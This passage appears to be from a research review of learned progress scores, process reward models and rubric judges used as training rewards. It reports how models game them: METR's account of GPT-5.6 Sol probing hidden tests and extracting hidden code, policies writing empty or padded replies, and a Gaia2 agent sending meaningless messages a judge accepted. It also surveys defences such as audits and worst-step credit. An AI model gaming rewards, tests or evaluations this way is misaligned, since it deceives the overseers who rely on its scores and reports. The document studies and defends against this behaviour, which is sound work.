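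The scores are less convincing as a measure of progress within an attempt. On Terminal-Bench, the average VOC was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones, so the scores mostly rose even when the agent was heading for failure. Some failed attempts may have made real progress before a late mistake, but the judge may also have treated a longer record as a sign of more progress. Kwok and colleagues call the score a calibrated estimator of progress, but VOC is a rank correlation, so it doesn't test whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70 percent chance of success.

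To test a judge directly, researchers could restart agents from intermediate states and compare the judge's scores with how often the agents then succeed. A judge will probably do worst when the transcript lacks the evidence it needs. For example, if an agent says an experiment worked but the transcript omits the data, the judge can't tell whether the claim is true. It may also miss mistakes that it would make itself.

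### How much the hidden checks establish

Most of the training experiments kept the verifier. TRACE, TRCA and SCRIBE included the final result in the reward, as did iStar on WebShop and VisualSokoban and the robot experiment with progress scores. Kwok and colleagues added the judge's scores to the reward for correct answers when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and the model needed about 10 percent fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. These results show that a substitute can make training with a verifier more effective.

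Choosing among finished attempts is a fairer test of replacing the verifier, because the judge chooses before the test results are known. But those attempts are fixed, while an agent in training changes its behavior in response to the score. TRCA comes closer to training without a verifier when all attempts in a group fail, because the agent then learns only from the rubric. However, this happens mainly early in training, and the verifier's results affect learning again as soon as some attempts succeed.

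In the missing experiment, engineers would train an agent with the substitute as its only reward, on tasks with tests hidden from both the agent and the reward model, and track the test results throughout. This would show whether the substitute works on those tasks. Applying the result to research or long-term advice would still mean assuming that the substitute works as well there, even though tasks with good tests tend to have clear requirements, which also make them easier to judge.

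SOTOPIA is the only one of these training experiments without an automatic check, and it used the same kind of score to guide training and to measure success. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem across research on long tasks. If the training signal and the evaluation share an assumption about what counts as progress, both can be wrong in the same way.

| Substitute | Standard adopted | Data needed | Evidence |
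|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to completion | the end of a successful recording | recordings of the task, or a general model that can judge images | up to 87.4% correct choices between robot videos, and faster learning on one simulated task with the environment's reward kept |
| Likelihood of a known answer | the reference answer | a short correct answer for every training question | average gains of 4.5 and 5.6 points over GRPO on four search benchmarks, with an exact-match check kept |
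| Rubrics | the criteria and their weights | a list for each task or type of task | higher scores on WebShop and search questions, with the final result kept |
| Preferences between attempts | whatever ranks one attempt above another | attempts of differing quality and a way to rank them | 9.1 points over RLOO on WebShop with a check, and gains of 0.14 to 0.48 out of 10 in hard SOTOPIA situations scored only by GPT-4o |
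| Language-model judge | the judge's reading of its instructions | a capable model and scoring criteria | gains of 2.1 to 3.4 points from choosing among finished attempts, graded by checks the judge didn't see |

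## How do agents game a learned measure of progress?

Agents can game ordinary checks as well as learned scores. METR (2026) found an extreme case when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

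METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimated time horizon depends heavily on how those attempts count:

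| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data at all for several of the long tasks, so every attempt METR had for those tasks involved cheating. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

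METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show how the model learned to cheat. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied cheating during training. In their logic puzzles, a model reads descriptions of several trains and has to find the rule that separates the eastbound ones from the rest, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checking program tests only whether the answer labels these trains correctly, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains also passes.

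Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the program that supplied the reward. With the program just described, the model increasingly gave answers that passed without stating a general rule. With a stricter program, which also tested each answer after renaming the trains, the model gave almost no such answers. This is good evidence that the flaw in the check caused the behavior, although the experiment covered only one kind of puzzle.

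If a learned progress model replaces the checking program, an agent still has an incentive to cheat, because it can earn reward by reaching states that the model overrates. The model's errors are harder to find than a bug in a test script, because the model scores any transcript, including kinds it never saw in training.

### How a rating error becomes a reward

Suppose engineers train the bug-fixing agent without a verifier and reward it for each change in a learned potential. The true value of an ending is the chance that the project's maintainers would accept the code. The learned model rates the starting state 0.3 and rates two possible endings as follows:

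| Ending | True value | Model's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad: neat code and a confident report, but the bug remains | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60 |
| good: a working repair with a plain report | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 |

The bad ending gets a higher reward than the good one, although it is worth much less. If three of the four attempts in a GRPO group reach the good ending and one reaches the bad one, the average reward is 0.4875. The bad attempt gets a credit of +0.1125 and each good attempt gets −0.0375, so training makes the working repair less likely.

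To see which errors matter, write each rating as the true value plus an error, Φ(s) = V(s) + e(s). Without discounting, the total reward for an attempt is:

[ V(s_T) − V(s₀) ] + [ e(s_T) − e(s₀) ]

The terms for s₀ are the same for every attempt, so the bad ending scores higher than the good one if the model's errors favor it by more than the difference in true value. In the example, the model overrates the bad ending by 0.70 and underrates the good one by 0.05. These errors favor the bad ending by 0.75, while the good ending's true value is only 0.60 higher. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, because it requires the true reward to stay in the sum.

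The measure's errors in the middle of an attempt cancel, so an agent still earns nothing by looping through the same states. But an agent can usually decide when to stop, so it can end the attempt in a state that the measure overrates. Some training algorithms also credit each turn mainly with its own reward, so they reinforce the turn that enters an overrated state and penalize the turn that leaves it. The agent then learns to enter such states and stay there.

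Adding up raw scores is worse than rewarding changes in the score, because it counts the error at every turn. An agent that spends ten turns in the bad final state would receive a total reward of 10 × 0.9 = 9.0, of which 7.0 is error. Rewarding changes counts the same error of 0.7 only once.

An average of the step scores stays between 0 and 1, but it rewards padding. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show that if someone adds m steps with an average score of ū to a solution of k steps with an average score of r̄, the overall average changes by:

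m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄)

If an agent adds four steps scored 0.9 to four steps scored 0.5, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even if the agent only claims in the new steps to have checked its work. Using the lowest step score prevents this, because extra steps can't raise a minimum. However, the minimum favors very short answers, as does Lightman and colleagues' product of step probabilities.

Training tends to find errors like these because it searches for high ratings. Suppose an agent can reach many endings that all have a true value of 0.2, and the model's rating errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest rating averages about 0.35 among ten such endings, 0.52 among 1,000, and 0.69 among a million. The model is equally accurate on a typical ending in all three cases, but a longer search turns up larger errors. Real errors aren't independent,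 and no agent tries a million endings for one bug. But reinforcement learning makes each overrated ending more likely once the agent has found it, so it doesn't have to sample blindly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by comparing a learned reward model's scores with those of a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true objective. According to a summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimizing the learned reward past a certain point lowered the gold reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues add in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) that larger reward models delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Because Gao and colleagues' reward models scored whole outputs, Tiwari and colleagues asked whether models that score individual steps have the same weakness.

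### Training on nothing but step scores

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM as the only source of reward. They also tracked how many final answers were correct, but did not use this in training.

The experiments used two PRMs, which score different things. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of eventual success after each step, so the reward for a solution was its score after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest step score.

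| PRM | Reward during training | Correct answers | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen | reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | fell to 0% | a single empty sentence |

With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up giving the same response every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes, so its lowest step score is nearly perfect. Nothing in this setup required the policy to answer the question, unlike in Lightman and colleagues' experiments.

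Tiwari and colleagues' tests on existing solutions help explain why one sentence could work for every problem. When they removed the question and gave the Qwen PRM only the solution, its score fell by just 0.07 on average, so the score depended little on whether the text addressed a particular problem. But when they changed the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution, the score fell by 0.85. The PRM can detect some mathematical errors, so the paper's conclusion that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" goes too far. An opening sentence without numbers gives the PRM no such errors to detect.

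The Skywork PRM rewarded long solutions with real mathematical content, so it was less obvious what the policy had learned. To find out how much of the higher reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. If better reasoning had earned the higher scores, rephrasing should have made little difference.

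| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| before training | 0.246 |
| after training | 0.641 |
| after training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 43 percent of that gain (0.169). Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so the drop probably wasn't a side effect of rephrasing itself.

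Much of the other 57 percent of the gain could come from wrong content that the PRM scored highly, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. Rephrasing preserves the content of a solution, including any false steps that the PRM overrates, so the gain that remains after rephrasing does not show that the mathematics improved.

The main limit of this experiment is that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy could barely solve AIME problems to begin with. An accuracy of 3 to 4 percent on 30 problems is about one correct answer, so the policy had hardly any accuracy to lose, and a program that checked the answers would also have given it very little to learn from. The experiment shows that reward can rise almost to its maximum without a matching gain in skill, but not that a policy capable of solving many of the problems would lose that ability, because such a policy could also earn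 high scores by solving them.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that adding optimized text to flawed solutions could greatly raise the scores the smaller Skywork PRM gave them, though the two larger PRMs were much more resistant.

### Stronger policies and easier problems

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained more capable policies on easier problems. Their main aim was to build a PRM without human labels or known answers. The method, uPRM, starts with a general language model that reads a solution with a mark after each step. To test whether the first mistake is at step j, the experimenters mark all earlier steps as correct and step j as wrong. The score for that position is:

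S(j) = log pⱼ(wrong) + Σ log pₜ(correct), summed over the steps t before j

Here p is the probability that the language model assigns to each mark. Suppose it considers the first step 90 percent likely to be correct and the second step 20 percent likely. Placing the first mistake at step 2 gives log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33, while placing it at step 1 gives log 0.1 = −2.30, so step 2 is the more plausible position. Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together, because language models judge more reliably when they can compare several cases. They then train the PRM to choose positions with high scores.

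For comparison, they trained a second PRM on the same solutions, using the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. They used each PRM to train three policies on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward close to the lowest step score. A full training run took 532 iterations, and they ran each combination of PRM and policy with three random seeds.

| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | uPRM |
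|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | reward hacking from about iteration 30 | reward hacking from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward hacking within 50 iterations | no sign of reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | reward hacking after several hundred iterations | no sign of reward hacking |

The policies also gamed the two PRMs in different ways. With the PRM trained on human labels, they learned to return empty or nearly empty replies, which still earned a reward of about 0.65. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and then stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the absolute value leads to two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and wrote nothing more. uPRM scored this reply 0.99.

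A weak policy can't explain all of these failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 80.1 percent on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, when checked answers supplied the reward. When the PRM with human labels supplied the reward instead, the same model collapsed within 50 iterations, learning to write nothing.

With uPRM as the only reward, however, the same model reached 82.9 percent, slightly more than with checked answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also did better with uPRM, by about four points on average across three benchmarks. These results count against the view that a policy will always hack a PRM when it is the only reward, but they don't rule out hacking in a longer run. Qwen2.5-7B did start to hack uPRM. Gadetsky and colleagues report 73.2 percent on MATH-500 for the last model saved before the hacking began, which someone had to notice in order to go back to that model.

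The reply with a score of 0.99 contains no false statement, so uPRM was right to judge the step correct. The mistake was to use that judgment as the reward for a finished answer, since the reply never gives the sum. An accurate value function would give about the same value after the opening step as at the start of the problem, so an agent rewarded only for the difference would receive almost nothing. But the Skywork PRM is meant to estimate the chance of success, and the policy in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment gamed that estimate with elaborate wrong solutions. Predicting the right quantity prevents an agent from being rewarded for an empty reply, but the agent can still exploit errors in the prediction.

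Gadetsky and colleagues also asked why uPRM led to milder failures. It differs from the other PRM in both its labels and its training method, so they trained a third PRM with uPRM's labels and ordinary supervised training. The Qwen2.5-7B policy hacked this PRM too, but by writing the whole solution as one long step instead of returning empty replies. This left the PRM only one step to score. The answer in their printed example is correct, which makes this form of hacking fairly harmless, although it defeats the purpose of scoring individual steps. They conclude that the labels mostly determine how a policy hacks a PRM, which is plausible, but they ran this test with only one policy.

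The two original PRMs had looked equally good when each chose the best of eight finished solutions to a problem. Averaged over three benchmarks, the chosen answers were correct 60.1 percent of the time with uPRM and 60.0 percent with the PRM trained on human labels. The solutions came from a policy that had never trained against either PRM, so probably few of them were empty or stopped after one step.

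### Satisfying a rubric while the answer gets worse

A policy trained with a rubric can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. In each run, the judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers but had no influence on training.

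Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They measured the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

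By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, most of the policy's latest apparent gains were not real by the panel's standard. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

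The training judges kept making the same few kinds of mistake. In 36 percent of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them. For the shop owner's advice, a judge making this mistake would give full credit for "checks cash reserves and estimates the rent" when the answer only estimates the rent. In another 35 percent, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, the answer discussed a related idea or the right general topic without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

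A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged with the rubrics. When the same panel compared the answers without rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, without the rubrics, the trained model's answers changed as follows:

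| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| completeness | +1.07 |
| factual correctness | −0.85 |
| relevance | −1.10 |
| conciseness | −2.91 |
| overall quality | −1.02 |

A possible reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or warning, and less than 9 percent was on correctness or things it should avoid. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a policy can raise its score by adding more material.

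This explanation fits the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the balance of the rubrics and training again. They also ran each setup only once. Since the panel consists of language models, the comparison without rubrics may reflect a bias toward shorter answers, but that wouldn't obviously explain the lower ratings for factual correctness. The trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, though we'd expect longer answers to contain more claims of every kind.

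A policy can also exploit the way a rubric combines its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up separate criteria, a policy can make up for missing a critical one by meeting several easy ones. In the shop owner's rubric, the weights were 3 for cash reserves, 2 for rent and 1 for the main uncertainty. Advice that ignores the reserves but covers the rent and the uncertainty scores (2 + 1)/6 = 0.5. Advice that covers only the reserves also scores 3/6 = 0.5. If covering the rent and the uncertainty takes less work, the reward gives the policy no incentive to check the reserves instead, even though that check could save the business.

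In practice, a judge has several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving a judge a known bias. They can then observe when a policy starts to exploit the bias and how the policy's reward diverges from the quality of its work. They use this setup to study which biases a policy discovers easily and which increase its reward the most once discovered.

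### What carries over to agents

Most of these training experiments involved a single written response. The experiments covered mathematics (Tiwari et al.; Gadetsky et al.), logic puzzles (Helff et al.), and medical and scientific answers (Mahmoud et al.). METR tested an agent but did not train it, and the agent's cheating was in coding tasks with hidden tests.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that involves both an agent and training. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier checks each action that changes something against a list of required actions. Details such as an email's recipient must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.

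When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks. The agent can make any number of lookups in these tasks, but the verifier examines only its final message to the user. The agent began sending increasingly complicated messages that contained no meaningful information but that the judge model accepted as correct. The exact checks didn't catch these messages because their content was free text.

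The Gaia2 judge checked whether the final answer was right, so this is a failure of a learned outcome check, not of a step-by-step progress score. It is still direct evidence that an agent in training can discover what a judge model overrates. The published verifier agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 attempts by agents using various models, but that is weak evidence of how the judge would handle messages from an agent trained against it.

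Learned progress scores may well be harder to game when they score agents. Much of an agent's transcript comes from its tools, so if the bug-fixing agent writes that all the tests pass, a judge can compare that claim with the output of the test command. An empty opening sentence would leave the code unchanged, and a progress model that takes the code as input should detect this.

However, an agent chooses which evidence its tools produce. After a botched edit, it could write an easy test, run only that test and report success. The transcript would then contain genuine output from a passing test. A progress model that has learned to associate passing tests with working repairs might rate this state 0.9, even if the maintainers would accept the code only 20 percent of the time. A long task also has more states than a short answer, so the agent has more places where it could stop with a rating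 that is too high.

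## Can the gaming be predicted or limited, and at what cost?

If agents exploit the mistakes of a learned score, engineers could look for those mistakes before training starts. But they would need the true score for comparison, and they usually use a learned score because no true one is available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an unusual task, in which a program can compute exactly how good an explanation is.

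### Measuring a scorer's mistakes in advance

The task uses access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block requests from software agents. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data contain credentials. The first rule that matches a request determines whether it is allowed or blocked. A language model reads the request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

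There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find the minimal sufficient reasons for every decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. For example, if the rules block a request because it sends credentials to a public website, the minimal reason consists of the credentials and the public destination, and the user's role is irrelevant.

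The exact score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, with recall R, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

The program subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the credentials and the public website scores 1. If it also cites six irrelevant features, precision (P) falls to 2/8 while recall (R) stays at 1, so the score is 0.4.

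Arunkumar and colleagues then built flawed versions of this scorer and tested them on sample explanations they had written with known citations, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. They measured each version's selection error, which is the probability that it rates the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect scorer has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5. They also recorded whether each scorer was optimistic (too generous on average) or pessimistic (too harsh).

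Next, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each scorer for 150 steps. The table shows the model's true quality after training, measured on 96 explanations for policies it had not trained on. Its true quality before training was 0.731. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Scorer | Flaw | Selection error | Average error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
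| exact | none | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| sufficiency proxy | checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| recall only | ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| outcome only | checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| random noise | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| stale policy | lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
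| coarse categories | confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| language-model judge | may misread what the text cites | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency proxy led to the clearest gaming. Adding features to an explanation never makes it settle the decision less firmly, so padding doesn't lower the proxy's score. In the first run, the proxy's average score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered, and received 1.00 from the proxy and 0.55 from the exact scorer. The explanations used slightly fewer words than before, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

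With the outcome-only scorer, nearly every explanation stated the right decision and scored 1. Credit depended on score differences within a group of attempts, as in GRPO, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model no learning signal.

Errors that mostly preserved the ranking did little or no harm. The stale policy's average error was larger than the recall-only scorer's, but it seldom changed which explanation scored higher. Results with the stale policy and the language-model judge stayed close to those with the exact scorer. One of the two runs with coarse categories lost 0.065, slightly more than the 0.05 limit the researchers had set for "harmless".

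Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the damage, meaning the true quality lost compared with exact scoring, as:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that changed the model. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the paper advises engineers to prefer a harsh scorer to a generous one. But the sufficiency proxy and the 15 percent noise had similar selection errors and did about the same damage, roughly 0.2. The proxy has the larger β because it changed the model in only 55 to 66 percent of steps, while the noisy scorer changed it in all of them. The practical difference in these runs was how easily an engineer could notice the problem. The noisy scorer's average ended below the true quality, which might make an engineer suspicious, whereas the proxy's scores were near perfect.

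The formula's numbers did not replicate. In ten runs with new software, which varied the base model, its starting skill and its numerical precision, the sufficiency proxy did damage of between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 before. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. Optimistic scorers again did more damage than pessimistic ones, this time clearly, and noise of 15 percent did damage of less than 0.02. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trained parameters and the precision of the weights, but none accounted for it. So the measurement can indicate that a scorer encourages gaming, but it can't predict how much quality will be lost.

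Before training, the measurement gave similar results on 14 real public policies. Training on them added little evidence because the task was so easy that even the exact scorer gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps.

To use this method elsewhere, engineers need examples whose true order they know. For the bug-fixing agent, they could take pairs of repairs that maintainers have reviewed and count how often a progress model rates the worse one higher. Research papers would be harder because experts can misjudge which paper is better. Suppose they put the wrong paper first 25 percent of the time, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with a true selection error of 0.05 would then have a measured error of 0.275, and one with a true error of 0.20 would have a measured error of 0.35. The gap between the models would shrink from 0.15 to 0.075, so engineers would need many more pairs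 to tell them apart. The examples also have to include the kind of gaming the agent will later find. Without padded explanations among the examples, for instance, the sufficiency proxy would have looked much safer.

### What the training record can't reveal

Engineers could also watch for gaming during training, when the logs contain every response and its reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that gaming can still go unnoticed. They study a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

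Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Training sees only p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward improves and correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.32. At any moment, correctness is falling if:

p · (growth of q) > (1 − q) · (growth of p)

Moya and colleagues also derive when the hacked share grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which to move the model's parameters to make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. The ratio of hacks to correct responses rises when:

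(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The right-hand term is never negative, and it grows with q because common hacks contribute more to the update. The left-hand term is positive if learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. If it is negative and large enough, training reduces the hacked share without any intervention. In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Training then increases the ratio of hacks to correct responses whenever hacks are already more common.

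An example similar to Zhang's cache example shows the limits of monitoring. Suppose a project's tests accept patches A and B, but one of them fails on an input that the tests omit. Both patches receive a reward of 1 whichever one is faulty, so the training records are the same in either case. No rule that uses only those records can determine whether hacks exist or which patch is the hack. Nor can such a rule guarantee to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because discouraging B reduces hacks if B is faulty but reduces correct responses if A is.

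This rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still be useful. A programmer who reads patch B may spot the omitted input because they know something about the task that isn't in the test results. Collecting more results from the same tests can't reveal the omission.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which a trusted source checks some of the accepted responses. Their correction first finds the parameter change that would make the known hacks more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and then moves the parameters the opposite way, on top of the ordinary update:

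correction = −λ P⊥ ∇p(audited hacks)

P⊥ performs the removal, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction does not change how acceptance grows, any reduction in hacks must be matched by an equal gain in correct responses. The proof assumes that audits cover every hack the policy might produce and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pull of the verifier's reward.

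The experimenters tested the correction on a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong ones before them, so copying the hint was a hack. The model had already learned from a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected examples. After GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when the experimenters audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter.

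The result from auditing a quarter of the responses is more informative than the result from auditing all of them, because anyone who can audit every response could simply use the audit's verdict as the reward. Still, the experimenters planted only one hack, copying the hint, so a few audits were enough to identify a direction that suppressed it everywhere. An agent that games a progress score in many unrelated ways would probably need more audits.

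### Valuing a solution by its worst step

When step rewards are summed, an agent can raise its total by taking many easy steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) consider this summing the main cause of gaming with PRMs. Their method, PURE, credits each step with the lowest score from that step onward, except that steps after the worst one receive 0.

Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The table uses invented scores for a failed solution.

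| Step | Score | Credit from adding later scores | PURE's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| restates the problem | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| describes a plan | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| makes a wrong calculation | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| states a conclusion | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Adding the scores reinforces the restatement and the plan but makes the calculation less likely. Cheng and colleagues observed that a policy trained this way learns to plan without solving anything. PURE instead lowers the probability of every step up to the mistake.

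The software needs only a small change. It replaces each score rᵢ with a weighted version and then adds up the results as usual:

rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the wrong calculation gets 99.9 percent of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. With PURE and no answer checks, the model reached 49.3 percent, about the same as the 48.3 percent it reached with checked answers. On one benchmark, methods that used the PRM needed about 30 percent as many steps as methods without it to reach the same accuracy.

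The model still gamed the PRM. At step 270, reward rose while accuracy dropped, as the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Gaming occurred in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3 percent comes from the best model saved during training, which no one could have identified without known answers.

The policy that learned to write one empty opening sentence for the Qwen PRM was also trained on the PRM's lowest step score. Both PRMs scored each step with no information about whether another would follow, and using the minimum score as the reward gives no credit for finishing. How long training lasts before collapse depends on more than the reward formula. Gadetsky and colleagues' policy collapsed within 50 iterations with the same base model, a similar reward and the same kind of human labels.

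Providing known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable in PURE's main experiment and raised average accuracy across five benchmarks to 53.3 percent. This was higher than training with every answer checked, but nearly all of the difference came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 percent compared with 60.0. On the other four, accuracy averaged 46.0 percent compared with 45.3. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few known answers can stabilize training than that mixing the two rewards produces a stronger model.

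When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, even training with some known answers became unstable. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

The worst-step rule suits mathematics, where one false step can ruin a solution, better than agents that can recover from mistakes. In the successful bug repair, the lowest advantage was −0.10, for opening the wrong file at turn 2. If the true advantages were used as the step scores, PURE would give turns 1 and 2 a credit of −0.10 and every later turn 0, so the search that found the faulty function would get no more credit than the closing report.

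### Letting an outcome check control the step scores

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts when a PRM can influence training. It addresses groups of attempts that all fail, from which GRPO learns nothing. A policy that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of the problems in the MATH training set, and after one pass through the data it still did so on 39.9 percent.

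VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when some attempts in a group pass the answer check and others fail. When all of them fail, it uses the PRM's step scores instead. For step j of attempt i, it adds up the scores from that step to the end, and then compares the sum with the average for all steps in the group:

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / σ, with cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,last

σ is the standard deviation of the sums. If every attempt passes, the PRM stays out of the update.

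The gate had a large effect. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the reported scores. GRPO alone averaged 24.8 percent.

| How training used the step scores | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| multiplied into one score for the whole solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |
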